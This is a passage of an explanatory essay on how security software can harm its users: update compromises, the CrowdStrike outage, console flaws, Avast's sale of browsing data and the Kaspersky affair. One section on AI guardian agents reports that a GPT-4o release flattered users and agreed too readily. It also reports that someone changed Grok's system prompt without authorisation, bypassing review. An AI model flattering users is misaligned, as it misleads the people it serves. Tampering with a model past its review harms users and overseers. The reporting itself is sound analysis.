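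If the attackers had stolen the private signing key, eScan's updater could have checked every file's signature properly and still installed the malware until eScan revoked the certificate. The lesson would then be to keep signing keys in separate hardware from which an intruder can't copy them.

If the signature was invalid, the updater either didn't check this file or ignored the result. In that case, the attackers only needed to break into one server, and a working check would have stopped the attack on every machine. This explanation seems more likely, because Windows and VirusTotal both rejected the signature. It is also more troubling for eScan, which had already had to fix its updater for accepting files it should have refused.

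### The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024

The most damaging security update so far was a faulty file of detection rules that CrowdStrike sent to its Falcon agents on July 19, 2024. No attacker was involved. The file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. The file was live for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

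CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between Falcon's rules and its code. Each rule has fields that can hold patterns, and Falcon compares each pattern with one piece of information about what programs are doing. One kind of rule had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 pieces of information.

At first this did no harm, because every rule of this kind had a wildcard in the 21st box. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st box. When Falcon tried to read a 21st value, it read memory past the end of its list and crashed.

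CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but its 12 automated test cases all used a wildcard in the 21st box. Another program checked each new rule before release, but it found nothing wrong because it compared the rule with the form, which had 21 boxes. Earlier rules of the same kind had run on customers' machines without trouble, which probably made the new ones look safe.

Because this part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the error stopped the whole machine. Falcon's driver also loads early in startup, so after a restart many machines loaded the faulty file again and crashed before they could download the corrected one. Staff had to start these machines in a recovery mode that leaves out most drivers and delete the file by hand, often after typing a long key to unlock an encrypted disk. By July 29, ten days later, about 99% of Falcon's Windows agents were back online. Linux and Mac machines don't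 use the faulty file and were not affected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

CrowdStrike then changed Falcon's code and the way it releases rules. Falcon now checks that a value exists before reading it, and the tests put a real pattern in every field. CrowdStrike sends new rules to a small group of machines first and checks the telemetry before extending them to larger groups. Customers have more control over when and where they receive new rules. The company also hired two outside firms to review Falcon's code, and Microsoft began to redesign parts of Windows so that security products would depend less on the kernel.

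CrowdStrike's analysis describes a rule file as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". The file contained no instructions for the processor, but Falcon's kernel code acted on its contents, so new data changed what happened in the kernel. CrowdStrike's release process tested data less heavily than code, although data could also crash machines, as this file did.

### What a staged release can catch

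If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, it would have reached 85,000 machines. If someone had noticed the crashes and stopped the release there, the other 8,415,000 would have kept working. But if the release had continued automatically after an hour, without anyone checking the results, the rest would have crashed an hour later.

A machine that keeps crashing during startup can't report the problem, so the vendor has to look for machines that have stopped connecting. CrowdStrike says that the number of connected Windows agents normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so someone who watched only the total could mistake 85,000 missing machines for ordinary variation. The loss would be hard to miss within the first group, because nearly every machine in it would have stopped connecting at once.

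Staged releases delay protection. If a vendor releases a rule in three stages and waits an hour after each of the first two, most customers get protection two hours late. This delay is surely worth it for most rules, but it may not be during a fast-spreading attack, when a vendor might shorten the waits.

Staged releases are less useful against deliberate sabotage. The eScan malware didn't crash machines, and it avoided those with tools that might have exposed it. An attacker who controls the servers may also be able to skip the stages. eScan learned of the attack partly from customers' reports, according to the article that andytan copied, so releasing the update to a small group first might have given some warning. But quieter malware could do nothing visible until the release was complete.

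### The management console as a second route

A vendor's update channel reaches all the vendor's customers. A management console normally reaches only one organisation's machines, but an attacker who controls it can use every command the administrators can.

The console for Trend Micro's Apex One runs on a central server. Trend Micro (2025) disclosed that someone who could reach the console over the network could upload malicious code and run commands on it without logging in. This was a command injection flaw, in which a program inserts outside text into a system command without checking whether the text contains commands.

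Trend Micro saw at least one attempt to exploit this flaw or a nearly identical one. In early August 2025 it released an emergency tool that blocked the known exploits but also stopped administrators from installing agents remotely from the console. The permanent fix, released on August 15, restored that function.

A flaw disclosed in May 2026 reached beyond the server to its agents. According to Trend Micro, an attacker could change a key table on the Apex One server to insert malicious code, which the server would then send to its agents. Help Net Security's *Actively exploited Trend Micro Apex One flaw gets CISA warning (CVE-2026-34926)* points out that this could turn a trusted distribution channel into a way to spread malware. Trend Micro rated the flaw's severity at only 6.7 out of 10 because the attacker first needed administrator credentials for the server. Someone with those credentials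 could already do a lot of damage, but the flaw let them go from one server to every machine it managed. Trend Micro again saw at least one attempt to exploit it.

Check Point's SmartConsole manages firewalls, which control traffic between networks, rather than endpoint agents. In July 2026 Check Point found a flaw that let an attacker without an account obtain a login token and sign in with full administrative rights. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-16232* (2026), the attacker could then change the rules on every firewall the server managed, alter other administrators' permissions, and possibly switch off logging.

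Attackers used the flaw before a fix existed. Check Point's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the victims were "a handful of customers", all of whom had left the management server open to the internet without limiting which addresses could connect. Check Point recommended restricting access to trusted addresses, which is an easy way to avoid this exposure.

CISA put all three flaws on its list of exploited flaws. The dates come from GCVE, a public database of software flaws, and from two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), *CVE-2026-34926* (2026) and *CVE-2026-16232* (2026).

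| Flaw | What the attacker needed | CISA listed it | Deadline for US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex One, CVE-2025-54948 | Network access to the console | August 18, 2025 | September 8, 2025 |
| Apex One, CVE-2026-34926 | Administrator credentials for the server | May 21, 2026 | June 4, 2026 |
| SmartConsole, CVE-2026-16232 | Network access to an unrestricted management server | July 22, 2026 | July 25, 2026 |

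Agencies had three weeks to deal with the first flaw and three days to deal with the last. This may be partly because CISA applied a newer directive, which sets deadlines by risk, to the Check Point flaw but not to the other two. Trend Micro's consoles have a longer history of such attacks. According to SecurityWeek, CISA's list already included ten other flaws in the company's Apex products in May 2026.

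Fixing flaws in a console won't stop someone who logs in with a stolen administrator password. An organisation can limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve any command that affects more than, say, 100 machines. Waiting for approval slows the response to an attack, so the requirement probably makes more sense for installing software than for cutting an infected laptop off from the network.

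### Kaspersky's customers and UltraAV

A vendor can also use its update channel as intended to do something its customers don't want. In September 2024 many of Kaspersky's US customers found that another product, UltraAV, had replaced their antivirus. The US government had banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the country and, from the end of that month, from updating it. Kaspersky had arranged for UltraAV's owner, Pango, to take over its American customers, and it made the switch through a software update.

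Kaspersky had told customers by e-mail that UltraAV would take over their protection, but many didn't expect one program to remove itself and install another without asking. Kaspersky said the update spared them a gap in protection. This was partly right, because an antivirus program without updates soon misses new malware, and some customers would have ignored a request to choose a replacement. But on current versions of Windows, Defender normally switches itself on when no other antivirus is active, so most of those customers would still have had protection.

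A signature check could not have helped these customers, because the update really did come from Kaspersky. A signature shows who made a file, but not whether the machine's owner would agree to what it does. The owners had given Kaspersky high privileges on their machines, and the update passed those privileges to a different company.

### When a new prompt is an update

An AI guardian agent will receive software updates like any other program, but its behaviour can also change without new code. Its behaviour depends on the language model, the tools the model can use, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the operator gives the model before it reads anything else).

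Suppose a guardian watches a phone for fraud, and its system prompt requires it to ask the owner before it stops a payment. The vendor then edits one sentence of the prompt, so that the guardian stops suspicious payments first and informs the owner afterwards. The guardian now behaves differently on every customer's phone, although the app hasn't changed. If the model and the prompt are on the vendor's servers, the phone downloads nothing, so there is no update for its signature check to examine.

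The tools a guardian uses can change in the same way, and its vendor may not know. If the guardian checks web addresses through another company's service, that company could start returning different verdicts or storing the addresses. The guardian would then make different decisions or reveal more about its owner, even though its own model and prompt had not changed.

Chatbots have already had failures of this kind. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days.

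OpenAI later said that its automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake with the 21st box, because its tests also left out the thing that went wrong. OpenAI's measurements from the small trial didn't reveal the problem either, which shows a weakness in staged releases, since bad judgement is much harder to count than crashes.

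Vendors can treat models and prompts like program code instead of settings. CrowdStrike already releases the AI models that run inside Falcon together with program code, using its slower route and the same tests and staged rollout. A guardian's vendor could do the same for prompts and tools. It could sign the model version, the prompt and the list of tools as a single package, have the guardian refuse to run any other combination, and record each package in a public log. This would not cover changes in an outside service's answers, so the vendor would have to test those separately.

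Staging would still miss rare errors. Suppose a guardian checks ten actions a day on each machine, and a new prompt makes it wrongly block one action in 10,000. A first stage of 85,000 machines would produce about 85 wrong blocks a day, few enough to be mistaken for ordinary complaints. A release to 8.5 million machines would produce about 8,500 a day. The vendor could look for such errors before release by running the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and having someone examine every case where the decisions differ. It would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-10,000 error at least once.

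## How security tools came to collect and sell their users' data

Security software also sends data from the user's machine to the vendor. The vendor needs some of this data to detect malware, but it can use the same data for other purposes. The antivirus company Avast sold its users' browsing histories for more than five years through a subsidiary called Jumpshot, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

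No US court tested the allegations in the FTC's *Complaint*. Avast settled in 2024 without admitting or denying them, and told The Record that it disagreed with the FTC's account of the facts (*FTC hits Avast with $16.5 million fine*). But the Czech data protection authority also investigated Avast and reached similar conclusions about part of the same conduct.

### From a web address to a browsing history

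Suppose someone clicks a link to a page that looks like their bank's. A browser security extension can check the page's address against a list of known fraudulent sites and block the page if it finds a match. But fraudulent sites often last only hours, so a list stored on the computer soon goes out of date. The simplest solution is to send every address to the vendor's server to be checked.

The server receives those addresses even though almost all are harmless. If a user's requests all carry the same identifier, and the server stores each request with its time, the vendor has that user's browsing history.

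Avast's extensions and antivirus programs collected the addresses of the pages people visited, their search queries, the addresses of images and trackers that loaded in the background, and the values of other companies' cookies, the small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a browser. An address can be revealing. The FTC looked at 100 entries out of trillions and found a paper on breast cancer symptoms, Google Maps directions, and a link to a French dating site that included a member's ID.

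In 2019, the researcher Wladimir Palant reported that Avast's browser extensions were collecting users' data. Mozilla, Opera and Google then removed the extensions from their stores, but Avast could still collect data through its antivirus program, according to Windows Central's *Avast sells search info, click data, and more to several giant corporations*.

### What Jumpshot kept and sold

Avast bought Jumpshot, a rival antivirus company, in 2013 and turned it into an analytics business the next year. Jumpshot then sold data to more than 100 customers, including advertisers, investment companies and data brokers. Many of its products listed each page a person had visited, the exact time, the type of device and browser, and the city. Most also included an identifier that stayed the same over time, so a buyer could follow one browser from site to site.

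Some products let buyers add to what they already knew. With the "Cookie Feed", a company could give Jumpshot the cookie values it had set in its visitors' browsers and learn what those visitors did on sites where the company had no cookies.

In December 2017, the advertising group Omnicom agreed to pay about $2 million a year for every click, on any website, by half of Jumpshot's users in the United States, the United Kingdom, Mexico, Australia, Canada and Germany. Omnicom could match Jumpshot's identifiers with those of two data companies, Neustar and LiveRamp, and license products made from the data to its own customers. The contract covered only those six countries, although *Statement of Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024), by the FTC's chair at the time, describes the data as coming from half of Avast's users worldwide.

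Jumpshot never deleted any of the data it received. By January 2020 it held more than eight petabytes, or about 80 megabytes for each of the 100 million people whose data it advertised. An ordinary web address takes up perhaps 100 bytes, so 80 megabytes is enough to store about 800,000 of them.

The FTC puts Jumpshot's gross revenue at "tens of millions" of dollars. If the total was below $100 million, Jumpshot earned less than a dollar per person over the whole period, which seems very little for years of someone's browsing history. Avast also passed on the data of customers who had paid for premium versions.

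### What Avast told its users

Avast advertised its extensions as a way to block tracking cookies, and its desktop program with the words "Shield your privacy". Chrome users could install an extension from the search results without seeing anything about the sale of data. From April 2018 Avast also offered its own browser, which it described as "Anti-Tracking" and which came with one of the extensions already installed. Users could not see or remove that extension.

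Avast first gave details of the sales in May 2015, on a web forum for technically minded users. Its chief technology officer wrote that Jumpshot's customers received only aggregated results, from websites where Avast could observe at least 20 users. The FTC alleges that customers received the records of individual browsers. New users of the desktop program saw a notice during installation, and at least one version described the data as fully "de-identified and aggregated". Existing users saw no notice, although Jumpshot sold their earlier data too.

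Until October 2018, the only reason Avast's privacy policy gave for collecting browsing data was to find the source of infections. The policy then began to mention "third party trend analytics", but still described the data as anonymous. In 2019 Avast asked users of some of its antivirus products to agree to the collection and sale of de-identified data, and fewer than half did.

Reporters at Motherboard and PCMag exposed the sales in January 2020, and Avast closed Jumpshot within days. Avast calls the closure voluntary, but the FTC points out that it had already sent Avast a formal demand for information.

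### Why removing names did not anonymise the data

Avast tried to remove personal details. According to the Czech Office for Personal Data Protection's *Decision*, it used a patented method that looked for rare values in web addresses. A value probably wasn't personal if thousands of people had visited an address containing it, but if only one person had, it might be a name or an account number, and the software could replace it with a word such as "private".

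This method can remove a name from a web address, but it left in place most of the order and timing of a person's visits, which are also distinctive. Avast also sent Jumpshot an identifier for each installation. Jumpshot had to replace it with a new one, but each installation always received the same replacement, so its visits stayed linked.

Suppose a data set covers 100 million browsers, and someone wants to find a colleague in it. The colleague mentioned reading a certain news story between eight and nine one morning, and one browser in 10,000 opened that story in that hour. This leaves 10,000 browsers. The colleague also looked up a particular film that evening, as did one browser in 10,000. If the two visits are independent, the expected number of browsers that match both is

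100,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1.

If the colleague is in the data, the search should return the colleague's browser and, on average, one stranger's. Adding a third visit of the same kind reduces the expected number of strangers to 0.0001. The searcher can then read everything else recorded under the colleague's identifier, including things the colleague would never have mentioned.

The searcher may need a few more visits, because real visits are not fully independent. People who read about a film, for example, are more likely to look it up. But some visits are much rarer than one in 10,000. The Czech authority points out that an online shop knows what it sold and when, so a single purchase could be enough to pick out a customer. The shop would then learn which other sites that customer had visited.

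In 2017, researchers at Stanford and Princeton identified real people from their browsing histories. People tend to click links posted by the accounts they follow on social media, so the researchers looked for the Twitter profile whose feed best matched each history. They correctly identified 72% of 374 volunteers. Avast objected to the Czech authority that the volunteers had supplied complete histories, whereas its own data had gaps. This is a reasonable objection to the exact figure, but gaps only mean that identifying someone requires a longer history, and Jumpshot had up to six years of data.

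In 2016, journalists at the German broadcaster NDR posed as a company interested in buying data and received a free sample that covered about three million German users. Some of it came from Web of Trust, a browser extension that rates how safe websites are. The journalists identified people in the data, including a judge and a member of parliament.

Avast also argued that its contract with Jumpshot prohibited re-identification. The Czech authority replied that the two companies could change their contract whenever they liked, and that users would find it hard to enforce. According to the FTC, some of Jumpshot's contracts with its customers, including LiveRamp, did not prohibit re-identification. Others prohibited linking the data to personal details such as a home address, but allowed buyers to link it to other identifiers. Jumpshot never checked whether buyers complied.

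Avast knew that people could be identified from anonymized data. In 2019 it shared an article on Twitter with the comment that "it's very easy to identify you in an anonymized data set", but later deleted the post.

### What the settlement required

The FTC's *Decision*, which became final in June 2024, prohibits Avast from selling or sharing browsing data from its products for advertising. Avast also had to pay $16.5 million and tell its users about the case. An independent assessor has to check its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

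Avast had 20 days to delete the data Jumpshot had received and any models, algorithms or software Jumpshot had developed from it. If Avast had been required to delete only the data, it could have kept a model that predicted people's purchases from their browsing histories. The prohibition on sales also covers such models.

The order has two apparent gaps. Avast had to tell buyers to delete their copies, but the order did not bind the buyers. The prohibition also applies to advertising, so it doesn't obviously cover sales to investment companies that want to predict a retailer's profits, and Jumpshot had such customers. Other parts of the order would still prevent Avast from misleading users about those sales.

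The FTC sent claim notices to 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast's antivirus software. It paid nearly $15.3 million to 103,152 of them, or about $148 each. Users of the free version, whose data Jumpshot also sold, don't seem to have been eligible.

The Czech authority fined Avast 351 million koruna, about €13.9 million, for passing data to Jumpshot without a legal basis over a few months in 2019 and for not properly informing users. Prague's Municipal Court (Městský soud v Praze, 2025) agreed that Avast had broken the law but cancelled the amount of the fine. The authority had adopted Jumpshot's figure of 100 million users even though Jumpshot also had other sources of data. The authority now has to reconsider the number of users and the fine.

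### Data that detection needs

Security vendors have a good argument for collecting some data. If one customer's machine encounters new malware and sends the vendor a copy, the vendor can protect all its other customers. Microsoft described such a case after the Bad Rabbit ransomware outbreak of October 2017. Defender on a computer in St. Petersburg sent an unfamiliar file to Microsoft's servers. Their first analysis was too uncertain to justify blocking the file, and the computer became infected. The servers then ran the file in isolation, and Defender began blocking it for other customers 14 minutes after the first encounter.

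Without the Bad Rabbit sample from the first machine, more people would probably have lost their files. Collecting samples is risky because a suspicious file can contain private material, and Kaspersky's software once uploaded classified US documents from a home computer. But a vendor can analyse a file like Bad Rabbit without knowing which news stories the computer's owner reads.

Checking web addresses doesn't have to produce a browsing history either. Google's Safe Browsing service, which several browsers use, can work with a list of shortened hashes of dangerous addresses stored on the computer. The browser hashes each address and compares the first 32 bits with the list. It sends data to Google only when it finds a match, and then it sends just those 32 bits, which many different addresses share. Google returns the full hashes of dangerous addresses that start with those bits, and the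 browser checks whether any of them matches the full hash of the address.

Because the local list can be out of date, Google introduced a version in 2024 that checks unfamiliar sites in real time. It sends the shortened hash through a server run by another company, so Google doesn't see the user's IP address. This is more complicated than sending the site's full address, but it gives up little protection.

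Even a vendor that receives full addresses could drop the identifier and delete harmless addresses within days. A permanent identifier and six years of storage do little to help decide whether a page is dangerous now, but they were essential to what Jumpshot sold.

A vendor that collects too much data but doesn't sell it is harder to judge. In September 2018 security researchers found that several of Trend Micro's Mac apps, including Dr. Cleaner and Dr. Antivirus, had uploaded users' browser histories. Trend Micro said each app had done this only once, covering the 24 hours before installation, to check whether the user had recently encountered adware or other threats, and that its licence agreements disclosed the collection.

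That is a plausible reason for an antivirus app to look at recent history, but some of the other apps, including a battery monitor, had nothing to do with security. Trend Micro later explained that its developers had put the collection feature in code that the apps shared. It removed the feature and deleted the data, and Apple removed the apps from its store. If that explanation is right, nobody decided that the battery monitor needed browsing histories. The FTC's order addresses this kind of mistake by requiring Avast to record, for each product, who decided to collect browsing data, why, and when the company will delete it.

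### What an AI guardian can learn

An AI guardian agent may need far more data than an antivirus program. It has to read the conversation, perhaps over several weeks, to recognise that a friendly stranger is preparing to ask for money. A hash of each message would be useless, because the fraudster writes new messages for every victim.

The guardian can also infer things that nobody has written down. Suppose it reads a woman's messages and e-mails to protect her from fraud. She has cancelled a skiing trip, asked a pharmacist about folic acid and made an appointment at a clinic. The guardian could conclude that she is pregnant before she has told anyone. If it stores this conclusion to help it interpret later messages, deleting the original messages and e-mails won't delete the conclusion. Browsing histories allow similar guesses, but Jumpshot's customers had to analyse the data to make them,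 whereas a language model can make them while checking for fraud.

The FTC's order shows how rules written for one kind of data can miss another. Avast, now part of Gen Digital, added an AI assistant called Scam Guardian to its free antivirus program in 2025. The order covers new products sold under the Avast name, but its ban on sales applies to "Browsing Information", meaning web addresses, search queries, cookie values and what people type into forms on websites. A summary of someone's text messages probably falls outside this definition, though the order's broader rules on honesty and privacy safeguards would apply to it.

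Vendors already handle this data in very different ways. Google's Scam Detection for Pixel phones listens to calls for patterns typical of fraud and warns the user. It is off by default, and Google says the phone does all the analysis and neither stores the audio nor sends it to the company. If so, Google has no call audio to review or train on, though an outsider would have to examine what leaves the phone to confirm this. A similar feature checks text messages. If the user reports a conversation, the phone sends recent messages from that sender to Google, so one person's report can help protect others.

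Security Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the customer has more to decide about its data. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, the company doesn't use customers' data to train its foundation models, the general models the service runs on. An administrator can choose whether Microsoft's staff may review prompts and responses to improve the product and its specialised security models, but the employees whose e-mails appear in those prompts can't.

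General assistants can keep data much longer. Under Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app, consumers' chats stayed in their accounts for 18 months by default. Human reviewers read some of them, and Google kept those for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Google first disconnected reviewed chats from the user's account, but this has the same weakness as Avast's method, since a long conversation about someone's job, family and illness can identify its author without a name. A guardian that ran on such terms would expose more than an assistant does, because it reads everything, including what people would choose not to tell an assistant.

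### How Microsoft redesigned Recall

In May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that took a picture of the screen every few seconds, extracted the text and stored it in a searchable database so that users could find anything they had seen. Microsoft stressed that the pictures stayed on the computer, and it planned to turn Recall on by default on new machines that supported it.

Microsoft couldn't sell the data because it stayed on the computer, but intruders could still steal it. Kevin Beaumont and other security researchers found that in early versions, any program running under the user's account could read the text database. Malware could copy a record of the past few months in seconds, instead of waiting for someone to type a password or open a private message.

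Microsoft postponed the release and redesigned Recall. Users now have to switch it on themselves, and they have to confirm their identity with Windows Hello (a face, fingerprint or PIN) before they can search. Recall encrypts the pictures and processes them in a part of memory that even an administrator's programs can't normally read. Users can also remove Recall completely. Microsoft began the general release in April 2025, almost a year late.

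These changes answer most of the original criticism, and a guardian that keeps a record of what it reads should probably have all of them from the start. Microsoft also added a filter meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, but it has worked less well. When Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware tested a preview in December 2024, the filter blocked the payment pages of two online shops but missed a card number typed into Notepad. Software can recognise a payment form fairly easily, but recognising every sensitive thing a person might write is much harder.

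The redesign also did nothing for people whose messages appear on someone else's screen, since only the owner of the computer is asked to agree to Recall. In May 2025 the developers of the messaging app Signal began marking its Windows app as copyrighted video, which made it appear blank in Recall's pictures. They complained that Microsoft had given them no better way to opt out, and warned that the setting could interfere with screen readers for blind users. If a messaging app hid its contents from an AI guardian in the same way, it would protect the privacy of the user's friends, but the guardian could no longer detect a fraudster who wrote to the user there.

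## Security software and the interests of states

Jumpshot's customers wanted browsing histories in bulk, but a government may want the files on one machine, such as a diplomat's laptop. The company that makes the laptop's antivirus can already reach those files. The best-known dispute about this access concerns Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus software the United States banned in 2024. China and Russia have raised much the same objection to Western vendors, and some governments have ordered people to install the government's own "protective" apps.

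### Four ways for a state to use security software

A state can compel a vendor to hand over a customer's data or to send that customer an altered update, and it may forbid the vendor to tell anyone. The staff who carry out the order may dislike it as much as the customer would.

A state can also hack a vendor and use the vendor's access without its knowledge. In 2015, The Intercept published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. They showed that the British agency GCHQ had been reverse-engineering Kaspersky's software, partly to exploit it and partly to evade it. An NSA presentation listed more than 20 other antivirus companies as possible targets, none of them American or British.

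Some vendors cooperate willingly. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had it sell many customers machines whose encryption the agencies could break.

A state can also order people to install an app that it describes as protection. The state decides what the app does, so it does not need to subvert anyone's product.

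Compulsion, hacking and willing cooperation each call for a different defence. Better network security may keep foreign hackers out of a vendor's systems, but it won't help against a legal order, and an honest vendor can still be hacked or compelled. The Kaspersky affair is hard to judge because all three can look identical from outside. In each case, a file leaves the customer's machine through the vendor's software.

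### The NSA worker's files

In October 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers working for the Russian government had stolen NSA files from a contractor's home computer in 2015. The files described how the agency breaks into foreign networks and defends against attacks. The hackers had apparently found them through the contractor's Kaspersky antivirus. SecurityWeek noted that the Journal left open whether Kaspersky had knowingly helped or the hackers had exploited its software without the company's involvement.

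*How Israel caught Russian hackers scouring the world for U.S. secrets* (2017), a New York Times article reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, then reported that Israeli intelligence officers had broken into Kaspersky's network in 2014. There they saw Russian government hackers using the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of US intelligence programmes. Israel gave the NSA screenshots and other evidence.

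The article relies on unnamed current and former officials, who did not know whether anyone at Kaspersky was complicit. There is better evidence for the break-in at Kaspersky, because the company published a report on it in June 2015. The report did not name Israel, but the company's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, later said that the intruders had "offices North of Tel-Aviv", according to *Israel Exposed Russian Hack into U.S. Intelligence, the New York Times Reports* (Kahan, 2017).

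Kaspersky's *Investigation Report for the September 2014 Equation malware detection incident* gives a more ordinary explanation. In 2014 the company was studying malware from what it called the Equation Group, which researchers later linked to the NSA. It sent rules for detecting this malware to its customers' machines. Between September and November, a computer in the Baltimore area triggered many of these rules. Kaspersky's software detected 37 different files on the computer and automatically uploaded them, along with the archives containing them.

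One archive held malware, what appeared to be its source code, and four Word documents with classification markings. The analyst who opened it told Eugene Kaspersky, who ordered the company to delete it. The company kept only the malware. According to Fortune (2017), the company said that no third party had seen the source code and denied that its programs had searched for keywords.

On October 4, 2014, the computer's owner ran an infected program that came with a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, apparently after switching off Kaspersky's software. The malware gave outsiders a way in. Kaspersky's records list 121 alerts on the machine over two months that were unrelated to the Equation Group, so Russian hackers may have taken the files without using the antivirus.

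Kaspersky's account shows how secret files could have reached the company without anyone intending it. Antivirus programs routinely upload unfamiliar malware, and the computer's owner seems to have written malware as a job. But the account doesn't rule out the Times's version. Kaspersky found no sign that the files had left its network, but intruders had previously gone unnoticed in that network for months. Russian spies could also have been in the network, or an employee could have helped them.

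Kaspersky also found a rule from 2015 containing the patterns "\*secret\*" and "\*pass\*". It said an analyst had written the rule to recognise another group's malware, which used those patterns to choose files to steal. The company suggested that a spy who saw the analyst's screen might have mistaken the rule for a search for secrets. That could explain a misleading screenshot, but it doesn't easily explain searches for the code names of American programmes.

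The worker was probably Nghia Hoang Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit. The US Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* reports that Pho received 66 months in prison for keeping top secret material at home between 2010 and 2015. His job, the dates and his home in Ellicott City, Maryland, near Baltimore, all fit Kaspersky's account. But the press release mentions neither Kaspersky nor Russia, and Engadget's *Former NSA staffer will go to prison for taking top secret documents* (2018) notes that the US government never confirmed a connection.

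Kaspersky admits that its software copied apparently classified files from an American computer. No one has publicly established whether those files went from Kaspersky to Russian intelligence or, if they did, who helped.

### The American case against Kaspersky

In September 2017, before these articles appeared, the US Department of Homeland Security gave federal agencies 90 days to remove Kaspersky's products. Congress later passed a broader ban. Kaspersky sued, pointing out that the department's own officials had testified that there was no conclusive evidence the company had ever helped anyone breach government systems.

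Kaspersky argued that Congress's ban on its software punished it without a trial, which the US Constitution forbids, according to Justia's *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018). A federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Tatel's opinion (2018) traced the original order to concern about what Russia could do with Kaspersky's access to federal computers. The court regarded the ban as a precaution, so the government didn't have to prove that the company had done anything wrong.

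The 2017 ban covered only federal systems, although the files that prompted so much concern had been on a home computer. In June 2024 the Department of Commerce extended the ban to everyone in the United States. The *Final Determination* (2024) from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the argument in three steps.

The first step is that Kaspersky falls under Russian jurisdiction. It develops much of its software in Russia, a Russian company holds the rights to that software, and its majority owner, Eugene Kaspersky, lives in Russia. Russian law requires companies to assist the FSB, the country's domestic security service. According to an expert report cited by Commerce, companies may also have to install equipment supplied by the FSB to obtain information stored on computers. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with the FSB's requests.

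Kaspersky's software can read the files on a customer's machine, and its online service collects details such as the device's location, running applications and some of the websites visited. The service uploads suspicious files according to rules that Kaspersky can change daily. Commerce argued that someone could write a rule to look for sensitive information instead of malware. Other companies build Kaspersky's code into their own products, so some customers wouldn't know they were using it.

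In the third step, Commerce argued that Russia could use Kaspersky to install malware on American machines, or to withhold detection rules from chosen customers and leave them open to attack. Kaspersky also knows which machines run which versions of other companies' software, and it often learns of new flaws early. Russian hackers could use that information to choose targets and break in without Kaspersky having to send malware itself.

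Commerce overstated one technical point when it wrote that antivirus software "necessarily operates at the kernel level", but SYSTEM rights alone would allow most of what it feared.

The determination rests on what the software can do and what Russian law can require, and doesn't accuse Kaspersky of having done any of this to an American customer. Commerce also wrote that the risk does not depend on how well the products detect malware. This seems right, because a product could block criminals' malware for ten years and then, during a war, be used to break into the machines of a few defence contractors, with no warning in its earlier test results.

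On the same day, Commerce accused three Kaspersky companies of "cooperation with Russian military and intelligence authorities" and put them on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024). Commerce published no details. The government needs only "reasonable cause to believe" such a claim, based on specific facts, so the listing is far from a court finding.

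### Kaspersky's replies

Kaspersky (2024) replied that Commerce had relied on "theoretical concerns" and the political climate instead of examining its products. The company denied threatening US security and pointed out that it had exposed many hacking groups that targeted American interests. It had also offered to have an independent third party verify its products, but Commerce thought neither this nor any other proposed safeguard would remove Russia's power over the company.

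The determination can fairly be called "theoretical", but that isn't a strong objection to it. If a government secretly forced a vendor to attack a handful of customers, the public would probably never find out. A lack of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that there were none, and waiting for proof could mean waiting until the damage was done. Most customers also didn't have to give up much, since they could buy similar protection elsewhere. Commerce would have needed stronger evidence to ban something that Americans couldn't easily replace.

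The same reasoning is unfair to an honest vendor, because nothing it does can answer the accusation. Kaspersky could move servers to Switzerland, as it did for data from North America, and open its code to inspection, but the first step of the argument would still apply as long as its engineers and owner remained in Russia.

Kaspersky also told Commerce that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data that they couldn't link to a particular person. Commerce answered that this was an internal policy, which the company's leaders could change at any time, and that Kaspersky's licence agreement allowed it to collect device identifiers and locations. Avast had made a similar promise about Jumpshot's data, but a permanent identifier in that data made it possible to link records to particular people.

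Kaspersky gives a more technical defence in its report on the 2014 incident. The company says that a second team reviews each new detection rule and that competitors and outside researchers regularly analyse its rules, so someone would have noticed a rule that searched for secrets.

This works if every customer receives the same rules. Suppose that Kaspersky sent a special rule to just 10 of its 400 million users, while researchers examined the rules on 1,000 randomly chosen machines. The expected number of special rules they would find is

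1,000 × 10/400,000,000 = 0.000025,

so they would have roughly a 1 in 40,000 chance of seeing one. Kaspersky didn't say that it sends such rules, and Commerce didn't claim to have found any. But outsiders who study the public rules can't exclude it.

The company's warning about harm to customers is more persuasive. Kaspersky said the ban would mainly help cybercriminals. American customers could legally keep using the program after updates stopped, but its detection rules would become outdated. That was one of the harms Commerce had feared from Russia. Commerce gave customers about 100 days to switch and urged them to do so quickly.

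### China and Russia make the same argument

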